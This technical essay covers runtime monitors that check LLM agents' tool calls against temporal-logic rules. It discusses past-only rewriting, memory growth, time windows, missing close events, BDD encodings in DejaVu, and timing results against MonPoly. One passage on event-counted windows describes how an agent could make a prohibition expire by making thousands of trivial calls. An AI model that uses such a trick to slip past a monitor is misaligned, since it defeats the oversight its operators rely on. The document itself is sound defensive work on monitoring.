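The word "previous" lets the monitor catch late closes. In the example, the agent closes b at 10:40, 80 minutes after opening it. With a plain "not close(f)", this event would remove b from the relation before the monitor checked how long it had been open. At the preceding event, at 10:10, b had been open for only 50 minutes, so the monitor would never report the violation. With "previous", b stays in the relation for one more event, and the monitor flags it.

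Under this version, the monitor can process each event as it arrives. For each open file, it stores only the time of the earliest opening since the last close, because that opening becomes overdue first. In the invented session, this takes about 40 entries.

*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) describes "pastification", a general technique of this kind that rewrites future operators as past ones and delays the verdict. It notes that existing methods assume the data arrive in order. When an agent runs several tools in parallel, the record of a close may reach the monitor after the deadline even though the close happened on time, and the past-only rule then raises a false alarm.

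The monitor also needs an event to detect that time has run out. If the agent opens a file and then does nothing for five hours, a monitor that runs only when events arrive will report nothing during that time. The version with a future operator has the same problem, because it also relies on time stamps for the time. The program that writes the log can limit the delay to a minute by adding a clock event every minute. Over 48 hours this adds 2,880 events, or about 3% of the invented trace.

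For an obligation without a deadline, the natural moment to check is the end of the session:

end → for every f: not ((not close(f)) since open(f))

Checking for open files when the session ends gives "eventually" a definite meaning. Amjad and colleagues treat every observed trace as the beginning of an infinite one, which suits a server that never stops. A finished agent session is complete, so a file still open at the end was never closed in that session. The rule's author must decide whether the check should also cover files opened in the session's last hour, whose deadline had not yet passed.

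Researchers already write agents' obligations over the past. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) expresses four of them as past-only first-order rules. On eighteen traces of medical-evacuation missions, with 32 time points in total, MonPoly reported violations at the same six points as a monitor written for these rules. The traces are far too short to show anything about growth, but the agreement suggests that the translation was correct. DejaVu could check only the parts without time limits, because plain QTL has no time windows. For the same reason, DejaVu can run the file rule's end-of-session check, but the one-hour check needs MonPoly or a timed extension of DejaVu. Kekatos and colleagues' obligation had no time limit, so they could check it with DejaVu without weakening it, and DejaVu reported 347 violations.

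Rewriting the rule has drawbacks. The monitor reports a violation at the event where it detects the problem, rather than at the opening that caused it. The report can still identify the file, but identifying the sub-agent that opened it requires another variable in the rule, which adds a column to the stored relation. The monitor also never confirms that a particular opening complied.

A forgotten file violates the rule at every event after its deadline, so it triggers about 2,083 reports an hour in the invented session. The monitor can report the file just once by flagging it only if it is overdue now and was not overdue at the previous event.

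The monitor cannot prevent this kind of violation by blocking a call, because the violation is a missing call. It can raise an alarm, close the file itself, or refuse to open more files until the agent closes the overdue one. Some rules permit an action now only if something else happens later, such as a payment that someone must confirm within an hour. With a past-only version of such a rule, the monitor detects a missing confirmation only after the payment has gone through.

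### Violations that have become unavoidable

A past-only monitor can report no violation even when one is already certain. Suppose an agent must delete a temporary account before its session ends. Deleting accounts requires an administrator token, which the agent may request only once. If the agent returns the token while the account still exists, it can no longer end the session without breaking a rule. The monitor still reports no violation because the agent has not broken a rule yet.

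Detecting such situations is difficult even without data. Amjad and colleagues discuss the formula "eventually a, or eventually not a". It is certain to hold before anything has happened, because the first event will make one half true. But neither half is certain by itself, so a monitor that evaluates each half separately gets two unknowns, and joining them with "or" usually gives another unknown. For propositional rules, an algorithm can still find the answer by searching a finite automaton.

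For rules with data, no algorithm can do this in general. Bauer and colleagues proved it for a logic with future operators, and later work on predicting violations with DejaVu includes a proof that restricting the rules to the past does not help. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every case. A puzzle consists of two numbered lists of words, for example:

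| Number | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aa | baa |
| 2 | abb | aab |
| 3 | aba | ab |

A solution is a sequence of numbers that spells the same string from both lists. Here 3, 2, 1 works, because aba + abb + aa and ab + aab + baa both give abaabbaa.

The proof represents an attempted solution as a trace. Each letter is an event, followed by two events whose values mark which word the letter belongs to in each list. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so the trace may need any number of different marker values, which a first-order rule can compare. For each puzzle, one can write a past-only formula that becomes true only at the end of a correct solution. If the puzzle has no solution, every continuation of the empty trace violates the formula. A program that could always tell whether every continuation violates a past-only formula could therefore tell which puzzles are solvable,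 which no program can do.

MonPoly and DejaVu therefore evaluate a rule over only the trace seen so far, and their verdict can change from "violated" back to "holds" at the next event, for instance when an agent writes to a closed file and then to an open one. An operator who wants a session to count as failed after one violation has to record the violation separately.

Looking a fixed number of events ahead is possible but can take a lot of computation. With n possible next events and k steps, the simplest method tries about nᵏ continuations. If an agent can open, close or write to any of 20,000 known files, there are 60,000 possible next events and 3.6 billion sequences of two. The extension of DejaVu reduces the number of continuations to try by grouping values that are interchangeable in the stored relations. Under R2, any two open files have the same effect on later verdicts, and so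 do any two files that are not open. The method therefore needs to try only one file from each group.

The limits on prediction also limit how far a monitor can reduce its memory use. To store as little as possible, it would have to discard every value that can no longer affect a verdict. Toman shows that no method can always do this if the rule language is so expressive that one cannot decide whether a query ever has an answer. An optimal method would store nothing for a query that can never have an answer, but no method can identify all such queries. Rule writers can help by specifying in the rule which event makes a value irrelevant.

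### Choosing "since" over "once"

Under the rule "write only to a file once opened", the monitor stores 20,000 file names by the end of the invented session. Under "write only to a file opened and not closed since", it needs to store only about 40 at a time.

Only the second rule forbids writing to a file after closing it. This stricter rule is often what the author meant, because permission to use something usually ends at some point. Havelund and colleagues provide a notation that makes this easier to see. In it, [open(f), close(f)) stands for the period from when the agent opens f until just before it closes f, and means the same as "(not close(f)) since open(f)". If a rule's author can't name an event to put after the comma, the rule probably does need "once".

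The ending event need not mention the value. R1 allows an agent to send to any address that has ever appeared in the directory. If the agent works through a series of unrelated tasks, a better policy might accept only addresses looked up during the current task:

for every r: send(r) → (not new_task) since directory(r)

Each new_task event empties the whole relation, so its size depends on the longest task rather than the length of the session. However, the agent has to look up the same address again in the next task.

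The log should record an ending event only when the action has succeeded. *MENTOR* (2026) gives the example of a failed booking attempt, which does not fulfil an obligation to book a flight. If the log records close(f) when the agent makes the call and the call then fails, the monitor treats the file as closed even though it is still open, and flags the next legitimate write. Under the one-hour rule, the same mistake would hide a violation. It is safer to log the call and its successful result under different names and let only the result end the period.

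### When closing events go missing

A rule with "since" keeps the state small only if the monitor receives the events that end an obligation. Otherwise, entries accumulate and are never removed.

If the file tool crashes while 40 files are open, the operating system closes them but the log contains no close events, so their names stay in the relation until the agent opens and closes the same files again. Some tools never log a close, and for files opened through them "since" behaves like "once". Renaming causes a less obvious leak. If the agent opens draft.docx, renames it final.docx and then closes final.docx, the monitor tries to remove final.docx, which was never in the relation, and keeps draft.docx indefinitely. It also raises a false alarm if the agent writes to the file under its new name.

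These causes produce different patterns in a plot of the relation's size over time. The next table gives the approximate number of entries in the invented session, where the agent opens about 5,000 files every twelve hours. The crashes happen in hours 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the agent never reopens the files they affect.

| Situation | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Shape of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
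| The log contains every close | 40 | 40 | 40 | Level |
| Four crashes, each with 40 files open | 80 | 120 | 200 | Steps that never come down |
| The agent renames 1% of files while they are open | 90 | 140 | 240 | Shallow slope |
| 10% of openings go through a tool that logs no close | 536 | 1,036 | 2,036 | Steep slope |
| The rule uses "once" | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Steepest slope |

In a real session the number of open files fluctuates, which can hide a slow leak. Plotting the relation's smallest size in each hour helps, because the size falls back between bursts of normal activity, while leaked entries raise the minimum. The number of entries in the relation is a better measure than the memory of the whole process, because the list of names in DejaVu's basic form grows even without a leak.

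Leaks also make verdicts less reliable. Under R2, a leaked name permits writes indefinitely, so the monitor would accept a write to a file that closed hours ago. Under the one-hour rule, the same name causes an alarm once the hour is over. Running both rules on the same log therefore helps detect leaks with little overhead, because a run of overdue files that the file tool lists as closed indicates that close events are missing.

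The best repair is usually to change the program that writes the log so that it identifies files by a number that stays the same when they are renamed and, after a crash, emits a close event for every file that was open. Alternatively, the rule can treat a restart as an ending event by putting "not close(f) and not restart" before "since". DejaVu can evaluate this condition directly. MonPoly may reject it, because a restart ends the period for every possible file name at once and MonPoly needs finite tables.

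If the tool can report its state, the monitor may not need to store the names. The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* lets a rule read a tool's current state through functions that run while the model is generating a call. A rule for writes could then query the file tool to check whether the file is open, so a missing close event would do no harm. Each query would make the agent wait longer, and the result would only be as reliable as the tool.

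## Limiting how far back a rule looks

A time window lets a monitor delete entries even when no event ends the obligation. The window also changes which actions the rule allows, so choosing its length is a policy decision as well as a way to save memory.

### One time stamp per value

For a rule that looks back at most W, the monitor needs to store, for each value, only the time stamp of its latest occurrence. This is how the monitor handles R3, where W is 24 hours.

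For a rule that requires something to have happened at least A ago, the monitor stores the earliest time stamp instead. Suppose an agent may send to a recipient only if the address first appeared in the directory at least an hour ago, which gives people time to notice a planted address. The monitor can ignore later appearances because none of them can be an hour old before the first one is. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) uses this method for a rule that a system must notify a user within 30 days of processing data. Its monitor stores the current time and the time of the earliest processing event since the last notification.

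A lower limit like this doesn't save memory, because the monitor still has to store every address from the directory, as it does for R1. The monitor can remove entries only when a rule has an upper limit.

### Windows with two limits

Some rules set both a minimum and a maximum age for an event. Suppose an agent may transfer money to an account only if someone approved the account between 1 and 24 hours ago, which always leaves an hour to cancel. Someone approves account 17 in hours 3, 20 and 30, and the agent attempts a transfer half an hour after the last approval. The earliest approval has expired because it is 27.5 hours old, and the latest does not count yet because it is half an hour old. The approval in hour 20 allows the transfer, but a monitor that kept only the earliest and latest times would have lost it.

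The monitor therefore keeps a queue of time stamps for each account. It adds each new approval to the end of the queue. When an approval is an hour old, the monitor removes it from the queue and stores it as the account's latest valid approval, replacing the previous one. The queue only has to cover the last hour, but if someone approves the same account every minute, it holds 60 time stamps for that account.

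The monitor can avoid this by storing the periods in which a transfer would be allowed. The three approvals allow transfers in hours 4 to 27, 21 to 44 and 31 to 54. These periods overlap, so the monitor can merge them into a single period from hour 4 to hour 54. LoomRV, the monitor presented in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, stores such periods for rules without variables.

The number of separate periods has a limit that doesn't depend on how often approvals occur. For a window from A to B ago, the periods from two successive approvals stay separate only if the approvals are more than B − A apart. All approvals that still matter happened within the last B. For each value there are therefore fewer than

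B / (B − A) + 1

separate periods. This gives at most two periods for the window from 1 to 24 hours. For a window from 23 to 24 hours it gives up to 24, because a narrow window leaves more gaps. With no lower limit, A is zero and a single period is enough, which is why R3 needs only one time stamp per account.

### Windows on "since"

"A since B" with a window works the same way, except that the monitor also deletes all of a value's time stamps when A fails for that value. For example, if someone revokes the approval of account 17, the monitor removes every earlier approval of that account, including those still in the queue.

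Searching the queue at every revocation can be slow when it holds thousands of entries. *Efficient, Expressive, and Verified Temporal Query Evaluation* (Raszyk, 2022) describes an algorithm that avoids this search, used in VeriMon, an MFOTL monitor whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The algorithm keeps all values in a single queue and leaves revoked entries there. It also records when each value began satisfying the condition without interruption, and uses that time to recognise outdated entries when they reach the front of the queue.

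The next table adapts Raszyk's worked example to a rule about transfers. The rule allows the agent to transfer to an account only if someone approved the account between two and four hours ago and nobody has revoked the approval since.

| Hour | Event | Queue of approvals under two hours old | Latest approval in the window | Earliest approval since the last revocation | Transfers allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
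| 1 | approve a, b, c | hour 1: a, b, c | none | a: 1, b: 1, c: 1 | none |
| 2 | revoke a | hour 1: a, b, c | none | b: 1, c: 1 | none |
| 3 | approve a, b | hour 3: a, b | b: 1, c: 1 | a: 3, b: 1, c: 1 | b, c |
| 7 | revoke b | empty | a: 3 | a: 3 | a |

In hour 3, the approvals from hour 1 enter the window. The queue still lists account a among them, but the monitor has no uninterrupted approval on record for a, so it skips that entry. It adds the new approval of a only after doing so. If someone had approved a again halfway through hour 2, the monitor would have skipped the old entry because the recorded time would have been later than hour 1.

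Each approval enters the queue once and leaves it once, so the average work per event depends on how much data the event contains, not on the length of the window. Raszyk tested this on generated traces of 20,000 steps with six rules, three about the past and three about the future. VeriMon's running time stayed level both when he raised the number of steps with the same time stamp from 20 to 200 and when he lengthened the windows tenfold. MonPoly's running time increased with window length for all six rules. He did not plot memory use because he expected it to depend on both the event rate and the window length for every tool.

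Average latency can be low even when one event is slow. If an agent is idle for a day, its next event may make the monitor delete a whole day's entries before it can give a verdict. A clock event every minute would spread out these deletions.

### The rate-times-window bound

Suppose a temporal part of a rule gains at most r entries per hour on average over any stretch of length W. Every entry that the monitor still needs has a time stamp from the last W hours, and at most r × W entries can have arrived in that time. If the monitor keeps one time stamp per value, repeated values share an entry. This gives

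number of entries ≤ min(r × W, distinct values inside the window)

The invented session opens 10,000 new files a day. After 30 days at this rate, the relation for "write only to a file once opened" would reach the sizes below. The memory estimates assume 100 bytes per name, plus 8 bytes for a time stamp if the rule has a window.

| Window | Entries after 30 days | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|
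| None | 300,000 | 30 MB |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 7.6 MB |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 1.1 MB |
| 1 hour | 417 | 45 kB |

These figures apply only if the agent never returns to an old file. If it also reopens 3,000 older files each day, the 24-hour window holds 13,000 names. The estimate should therefore count all the different files the agent opens in a day, including those it has opened before.

For a rule that stores pairs, r is the number of pairs added per hour, which can be much larger than the number of events. Windows help especially with these rules because they can shorten both columns. For the formula "once (once read(f) and once contact(r))", the monitor could have to store ten million pairs in the 48-hour session. With a one-hour window on all three operators, and files and recipients arriving at an even rate, it stores about 13,000. The outer and inner windows add up, so some of these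 pairs come from events almost two hours old.

### Where the bound fails

The bound depends on the estimate of r, and a monthly average is too low if activity comes in bursts. Suppose the agent unpacks an archive of 50,000 files in one minute. A 24-hour window then holds about 60,000 names for the rest of the day, but the monthly average rises only from 10,000 to about 11,700 files a day. Anyone sizing the monitor should estimate r from the busiest period of length W.

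Bursts can also coincide with the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, by Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, describes a monitor that handles a few thousand events a day but runs out of memory when the number rises sharply. The paper points out that the rise may itself be a sign of something interesting, which makes the monitor's output especially valuable that day.

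A window limits how far back a rule looks, but not how many events can share a time stamp. If a log records only dates, millions of events can have the same one. Recording only dates also makes the window less precise, because "at most one day ago" covers everything dated today or yesterday. Shortly before midnight, the monitor therefore stores almost 20,000 names instead of 10,000.

If the time stamps don't advance, nothing expires and the relation grows as if the rule had no window. This could happen if the logging program stamps every event with the session's start time. A clock that jumps backwards causes a similar problem, because these monitors require time stamps that never decrease. The logging program can repeat the highest time stamp until the clock catches up, but after a three-hour jump nothing expires for three hours. If the clock jumps forward by a day, every entry in a 24-hour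 window expires at once.

The monitor may also keep expired entries for a while. VeriMon cleans up its record of earliest times only when more time than the window's upper limit has passed since the last clean-up. An entry that expires just after a clean-up can therefore remain for about that long again, so it is sensible to allow this record twice the memory that the bound implies.

Windows with two limits need a separate estimate if the monitor uses a queue. The queue stores repeated occurrences of the same value, so the number of distinct values doesn't limit its length.

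### Counting events instead of time

A rule can also define its window as a number of events. The invented session averages 50,000 events in 24 hours, so "approved within the last 50,000 events" is similar to R3 only while the agent works at a steady pace.

| Situation | 24-hour window | 50,000-event window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is idle over a weekend | Friday's approvals expire | Friday's approvals still count on Monday |
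| The agent makes 50,000 calls in an hour | Earlier approvals still count | Earlier approvals expire |
| The clock stops | Nothing expires | Approvals expire as usual |
| The log splits one lookup of 200 addresses into 200 steps | No effect | Approvals expire 199 events sooner |

With a window of 50,000 events, the monitor never stores more than 50,000 entries if each event adds at most one. This limit holds without an estimate of r. But the agent can make entries expire sooner by producing more events. If a rule forbids an action for the next 50,000 events, the agent can read a status file 50,000 times and then take the action. The agent can also wait out a clock window, but waiting a day is usually more of an obstacle than making simple calls.

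In some tools, time windows count events, even though the rule doesn't show this. Raszyk notes that Reelay, a monitor for past-only rules without variables, does not read time stamps and treats each step as one unit of time. LoomRV's discrete mode also expects one call per unit of time. To make its windows count seconds, the logging program would have to call it every second, even when the agent does nothing. That would take 172,800 calls in 48 hours, compared with 100,000 if it were called once per event. Its dense mode accepts a whole stretch of time in one call.

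### Monitors whose memory does not grow with the event rate

Basin, Bhatt and colleagues define the event rate as the number of events per time stamp, and call a monitor event-rate independent if its memory use doesn't depend on that rate. Havelund and Roşu's method for propositional rules about the past has this property, and so does a later version with time limits. To check the rule "no transfer unless there was an approval within 24 hours", which doesn't refer to account numbers, a monitor needs to store only the time of the latest approval, however many there were.

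Propositional rules about the future are harder because undecided events accumulate. For example, if a rule requires a backup within an hour after every write, and there are 100 writes a second, 360,000 writes may be undecided at once. However, all the undecided writes from the same second will get the same verdict, because the next backup will be either in time for all of them or too late for all of them. Basin and colleagues' monitor saves memory by reporting that a later write will have the same verdict as an earlier one, then deleting the later one. For this rule, it stores about 3,600 undecided conditions, one for each second of the past hour.

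The monitor must still record which write each condition belongs to, so it stores the write's position among the events with the same time stamp. The number of bits needed for this position grows with the logarithm of the event rate, so the method is called "almost" event-rate independent. Readers of the output must follow references between verdicts, but the earliest violation always gets an ordinary verdict.

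Raszyk's "multi-head" monitors give an ordinary verdict for every event, in order, while reading the stored trace at several positions. To check for an approval between 1 and 24 hours ago, the monitor reads at the current event and at a second position an hour behind. Whenever the second position passes an approval, the monitor stores that approval's time stamp in place of the previous one. It doesn't need a queue of approvals because they are already in the trace. For "since", it also counts how many events in a row have satisfied the first condition and checks that this run reaches back to the approval.

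This method needs memory proportional to the number of parts in the rule, regardless of the event rate or the length of the window. That excludes the trace, where each event must remain available until every reading position has passed it. In the invented session, the trailing position is about 2,083 events behind. The method therefore suits systems that already keep the log on disk.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to rules with variables, because the monitor then has to remember which accounts were approved as well as when. Basin and colleagues call growth with the length of the trace "inherent" in first-order rules over unlimited data.

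Raszyk conjectures that a multi-head monitor for past-only first-order rules could avoid extra memory for repeated values. Its memory use would be proportional to the amount of data, with no further dependence on the event rate or window length. He leaves this for future work, but VeriMon already achieves the corresponding result for running time.

### Fixing the memory before the session starts

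For rules without variables, LoomRV calculates the memory it needs from the time limits alone and reserves it when it builds the monitor. If an operator looks back at most b time units, the monitor stores at most about b/2 separate periods for it. The worst case is an operator that looks back exactly b units and whose input switches between true and false at every step, because no two periods then touch and none can merge. For a set of rules with N parts and a longest time limit of B, total memory is at most proportional to N × B.

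This makes the time unit important. With a 24-hour window measured in seconds, b is 86,400 and the limit is 43,200 periods. At 16 bytes per period, LoomRV's two buffers need about 1.4 MB in total. Writing R3 as 50 separate rules for 50 known accounts would raise the memory needed for the timed operators to 69 MB. Measuring time in minutes would reduce that 69 MB to about 1.2 MB.

In practice, almost all of this memory would stay empty. The rule "approved within 24 hours" has no lower limit, so it never needs more than one period per account, or 800 bytes for all 50 accounts. In LoomRV's experiments, memory use also stayed well below the limit because overlapping periods merged. Reserving enough memory for the worst case is still useful because the monitor never has to request more during a session. LoomRV checked 30 rules on a trace of a million steps in 0.8 seconds.

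If nobody can list the files and recipients beforehand, the monitor's maximum memory use can't be calculated from the time limits. They restrict how long an entry can last, but not how many different values will arrive in that time.

### Choosing the length of the window

A window can make a rule stricter or laxer. R3 is stricter than the same rule without its 24-hour limit, because the agent needs a new approval every day. Adding a 24-hour window to the rule that an agent must not pay the same invoice twice makes that rule laxer, because the agent can then pay an invoice on Monday and again on Wednesday.

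A shorter window makes the rule stricter if the monitor flags an action when it has no record of a value, and laxer if the monitor allows the action.

A permission that expires too early is easier to notice than a prohibition that does. The monitor blocks a legitimate call or raises a false alarm, and someone can extend the window. The monitor reports nothing when a prohibition expires too early, so it is safer to save memory on permissions first. A list of paid invoices takes little memory anyway, so there is little reason to put a short window on the invoice rule.

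To choose W for a permission, one can run the rule without a window on recorded sessions and note how old the permission was each time the agent used it. If no legitimate use came more than nine hours after the approval, a 12-hour window would have caused no false alarms in those sessions.

A window can also limit how much a relation grows when close events are missing. The relation described earlier grew to 2,036 names in 48 hours because 10% of the files went through a tool that logged no close. With a 12-hour window on "since", it would level off at about 536 names, but the monitor would then flag a write to any file that had been open for more than 12 hours.

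Shortening a window later is easier than lengthening it. Hublet and colleagues study when a running monitor can switch to a new rule using only its stored state. In their example, a legal deadline falls from 30 days to 15, and the monitor already stores the information it needs. If someone instead extended R3's window from 24 to 48 hours, the monitor would already have deleted approvals between 24 and 48 hours old. It could raise false alarms for the next 24 hours, until its records covered the new window. When the right length is uncertain, starting with the longer window is better.

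For more complicated changes, it can be hard to tell whether the stored state is enough. Hublet and colleagues prove that deciding this is PSPACE-complete for past-only rules without variables or time limits, and harder still with time limits. For first-order rules, they cite a method by Yuan that can make some changes in MonPoly but may miss others that are possible.

### Session resets and resumed sessions

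Clearing the monitor's memory at the end of each session also limits how far back a rule looks, but the limit varies with the session's length. If the agent works in 30 one-day sessions with 10,000 new files each, the monitor stores at most 10,000 file names at a time, compared with 300,000 without resets.

Limiting a rule to the current session affects it the same way as any other window. Under R1, the agent must look up each recipient again in every session. Under the invoice rule, it could pay an invoice at the end of one session and again at the start of the next. A prohibition that must hold across sessions therefore needs a relation stored outside the session's state.

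When a session is paused, the monitor must save its whole state, including what it keeps for "previous", and the time of the last event, so that it can restore them when the session resumes. Some monitors use the delay between events instead of absolute time. For these, the first delay after the session resumes must include the length of the pause.

Alternatively, the monitor can rebuild its state from the log. Hublet and colleagues name two disadvantages of restarting a monitor this way: someone must have saved enough of the log, and the monitor may have to reprocess a large part of it. Windows reduce both problems. For R3, the monitor has to read only the last 24 hours of the log before the resumption, while for R1 it has to read the log from the beginning.

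The effect of a time limit also depends on whether time counts while the agent is paused. Suppose approvals last 24 hours, and someone approves an account an hour before a three-day pause. When the agent resumes, the approval has expired if the log uses ordinary clock time, but has 23 hours left if the log counts only active time. Clock time is usually safer for permissions, because circumstances may have changed during the pause. Active time is safer for prohibitions, because the agent can't make a prohibition expire by pausing.

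Other people and programs may also change things while the monitor is off. If an administrator revokes a recipient's access to a file during the pause, R4's relation still contains that recipient and file, so the monitor would allow the agent to share the file. The logging program should record changes made during the pause, or the monitor should reload the current access list before the agent continues.

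How far back a rule must look also depends on what the agent retains. Suppose a rule forbids sending e-mail outside the company after the agent has read a confidential file. If the agent resumes with the earlier conversation in its context, it can still leak the file's contents, so the prohibition must stay in force. The monitor can safely drop the prohibition only if the agent restarts without that conversation or any notes or files containing the same information.

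## Storing the values in binary decision diagrams

Time windows and ending events reduce the number of entries in a stored relation. A monitor can also save memory by storing the same entries more compactly. MonPoly keeps a separate row for each entry, whereas DejaVu stores each relation as a binary decision diagram (BDD). The size of a BDD depends more on how regular the entries are than on how many there are.

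### How a diagram represents a set

A BDD represents a set of bit strings. Suppose a monitor has seen three files, a, b and c, and encoded them as 000, 001 and 010. The set {a, c} then corresponds to a function that takes three bits and returns 1 for 000 and 010, and 0 for every other string.

A decision tree can compute this function by testing the first bit, then the second, then the third, and ending at a leaf marked 0 or 1. A tree for three bits has seven tests and eight leaves, and each further bit roughly doubles its size. Two simplifications turn the tree into a BDD. If two parts of the tree are identical, one copy is enough and both branches can lead to it. If both branches of a test lead to the same place, that bit makes no difference and one can remove the test. For {a, c}, two tests remain:

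| Test | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | Test the third bit | Not in the set |
| Third bit | In the set | Not in the set |

The second bit has dropped out because a and c differ only in that bit. Each remaining test is a node of the diagram, and the number of nodes determines how much memory the diagram takes. If the order of the bits is fixed, every set has exactly one BDD. The empty set is therefore always represented by the leaf 0, so a monitor can detect it immediately.

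### Numbering the values

When a value such as a file name first appears, DejaVu gives it the next unused number, regardless of its text, and uses that number, written in k bits, as the value's code in the diagram. A hash table records each value's number so that DejaVu can reuse it when the value recurs. According to the tool's documentation, California Institute of Technology's *DejaVu* (2020), k is 20 by default.

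The codes that DejaVu has not yet assigned represent all the values it has not yet seen. Suppose k is 3 and the agent closes file b, whose code is 001. The BDD for "close(f)" returns 1 only for 001. To get "not close(f)", DejaVu swaps the leaves 0 and 1, so the new BDD returns 1 for the other seven codes. Two of these belong to a and c. The other five, from 011 to 111, represent every file name that has not appeared, and the agent is not closing any of those files either. If a fourth file later appears and takes the code 011, the BDD for "not close(f)" already returns 1 for it.

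Negation adds little overhead because it swaps the diagram's leaves without changing the number of nodes. DejaVu can therefore accept "not" anywhere in a rule, even where the result is an infinite set that MonPoly's tables could not hold.

DejaVu must always leave at least one code unassigned. It assigns codes in increasing order, so it reserves the last one, 111. If DejaVu assigned all eight codes and the agent then opened all eight files, the BDD for "once open(f)" would return 1 for every code. The formula "for some f, not once open(f)" would then be false, although there are infinitely many file names the agent has never opened. With k bits, DejaVu can therefore assign codes to at most 2ᵏ − 1 values.

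Sometimes a rule's author wants to quantify only over values that have appeared so far. DejaVu writes this as lowercase "exists" and uses capitalized "Exists" to quantify over all possible values. With "exists", the formula above is true only if some file has appeared in the log without the agent ever opening it.

If the codes run out, the monitor can add a bit in front of the existing ones. Havelund and colleagues give a formula for the new diagram, where B is the old one and y is the new bit:

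new B = (B and not y) or (B with all its old bits set to 1, and y)

The first half puts a 0 in front of each old code and keeps its result. Codes with a 1 in front represent unseen values, so the second half gives them all the result that the all-ones code used to have. In the example, "not close(f)" returned 1 for 111. After the extension, it returns 1 for 0111 and for all eight codes that begin with 1. It still returns 0 for file b, whose new code is 0001.

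Version 2.1 of the tool stops with an error message instead of adding a bit. With 20 bits, this happens only after about a million distinct values of one variable. The 20,000 files in the invented session would fit into 15 bits. A monitor that stops mid-session can no longer check anything, so it is better to choose too many bits than too few.

### Updating the diagrams at each event

DejaVu follows Havelund and Roşu's method for propositional rules, but keeps two BDDs instead of two bits for every part of the rule. The next table shows how it computes each operator.

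| In the rule | Operation on the diagrams |
|---|---|
| A or B | Combine the two diagrams with "or" |
| A and B | Combine the two diagrams with "and" |
| not A | Swap the leaves 0 and 1 |
| previous A | Take A's diagram from the event before |
| A since B | B now, or (A now and the diagram for "A since B" from the event before) |
| for some x, A | For each bit of x, combine with "or" the diagram in which that bit is 0 and the one in which it is 1 |

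For "for every x, A", DejaVu negates A, applies "for some x" and negates the result.

If a relation has several columns, DejaVu puts their codes side by side. In a relation between files and recipients, for example, a diagram for a set of files tests only the file bits. It therefore represents every pairing of a file in the set with a recipient, and logical "and" can combine it directly with a diagram for a set of recipients.

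Havelund and colleagues illustrate the method with their rule about file access modes:

for every f: close(f) → for some m, once open(f, m)

Their trace has three events: open(input, read), open(output, write) and close(out). The last event closes "out", which is a different file from "output" and was never opened. With three bits per variable, the files "input", "output" and "out" get the codes 000, 001 and 010, in order of appearance. The modes are numbered separately, so "read" is 000 and "write" is 001.

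| Part of the rule | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(f, m) | (input, read) | (output, write) | none |
| once open(f, m) | (input, read) | (input, read), (output, write) | (input, read), (output, write) |
| for some m, once open(f, m) | input | input, output | input, output |
| close(f) | none | none | out |
| close(f) → for some m, once open(f, m) | every file | every file | every file except out |
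| The whole rule | holds | holds | violated |

After the second event, the relation for "once" contains the strings 000 000 and 001 001. Removing the mode leaves the file codes 000 and 001, whose BDD tests only the first two bits. At the third event, DejaVu computes the implication as "not close(f)" or "for some m, once open(f, m)". The resulting BDD returns 1 for every code except 010. The rule begins with "for every f", so this exception makes it false.

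### How large the diagrams become

A BDD is smallest when the numbers in the set follow a simple pattern. The 20,000 files in the invented session are numbered from 0 to 19,999, so the BDD for the set of all files only has to test whether a number is below 20,000. It compares the two numbers in binary, starting with the most significant bit, and needs at most one node per bit. The last five binary digits of 20,000 are zeros, so the last five of the 20 bits don't affect the result and only the other 15 need a node.

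A random selection of files has no pattern to exploit. The next table gives the number of nodes for several relations in the invented session, with 20 bits per variable and the file's bits before the recipient's. The figures for random selections are rough estimates.

| Stored relation | Entries | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 20,000 | 15 |
| The 40 files that appeared most recently | 40 | 21 |
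| 40 files chosen at random | 40 | about 200 |
| 1,000 files chosen at random | 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| 10,000 files chosen at random | 10,000 | about 2,750 |
| Every file paired with every recipient | 10,000,000 | 33 |
| 100,000 file-recipient pairs chosen at random | 100,000 | about 90,000 |

The diagram for the relation of ten million pairs is small because the file and the recipient are independent. It uses 15 nodes to check the file and then another 18 to check the recipient, so its size is the sum of the two rather than their product. The relation comes from "once (once read(f) and once contact(r))", for which a plain table takes 160 MB. Leaving the superfluous outer "once" in a rule therefore does little harm in DejaVu.

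R4, which concerns access grants, doesn't benefit in the same way. If people grant access pair by pair without a pattern, the diagram needs nearly one node per pair. A node typically takes about as much memory as a row with two numbers, so the diagram saves little memory. Havelund and colleagues give the product of the numbers of values as the worst-case size, but say diagrams are often much smaller.

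These counts exclude the hash table, which still holds all 20,000 file names even if the diagram has 15 nodes. A rule with one variable can therefore take as much memory in DejaVu as in a plain list of names, and it takes considerably more under R2. *BDDs on the run* describes a method for discarding values that can no longer affect the verdict.

### The 2017 comparison with MonPoly

Havelund and colleagues compared the speed of DejaVu and MonPoly on three rules, using a Mac with two six-core processors and 32 GB of memory. The ACCESS rule lets a user access a file only while the user is logged in and the file is open. The FILE rule requires that any file someone closes was open in some mode. The FIFO rule requires that each item enter and leave a queue at most once, that it leave only after entering, and that items leave in the order they arrived. The next table gives the running times in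 seconds.

| Rule | Events | DejaVu, 20 bits | DejaVu, 40 bits | DejaVu, 60 bits | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 11,006 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| ACCESS | 110,006 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 241.9 |
| ACCESS | 1,100,006 | 36.8 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 58,455.8 |
| FILE | 11,004 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| FILE | 110,004 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 7,348.7 |
| FILE | 1,100,004 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 59.5 | not finished in 16 hours |
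| FIFO | 5,051 | 195.4 | out of memory | no result | 158.3 |
| FIFO | 10,101 | program error | no result | no result | 1,140.0 |

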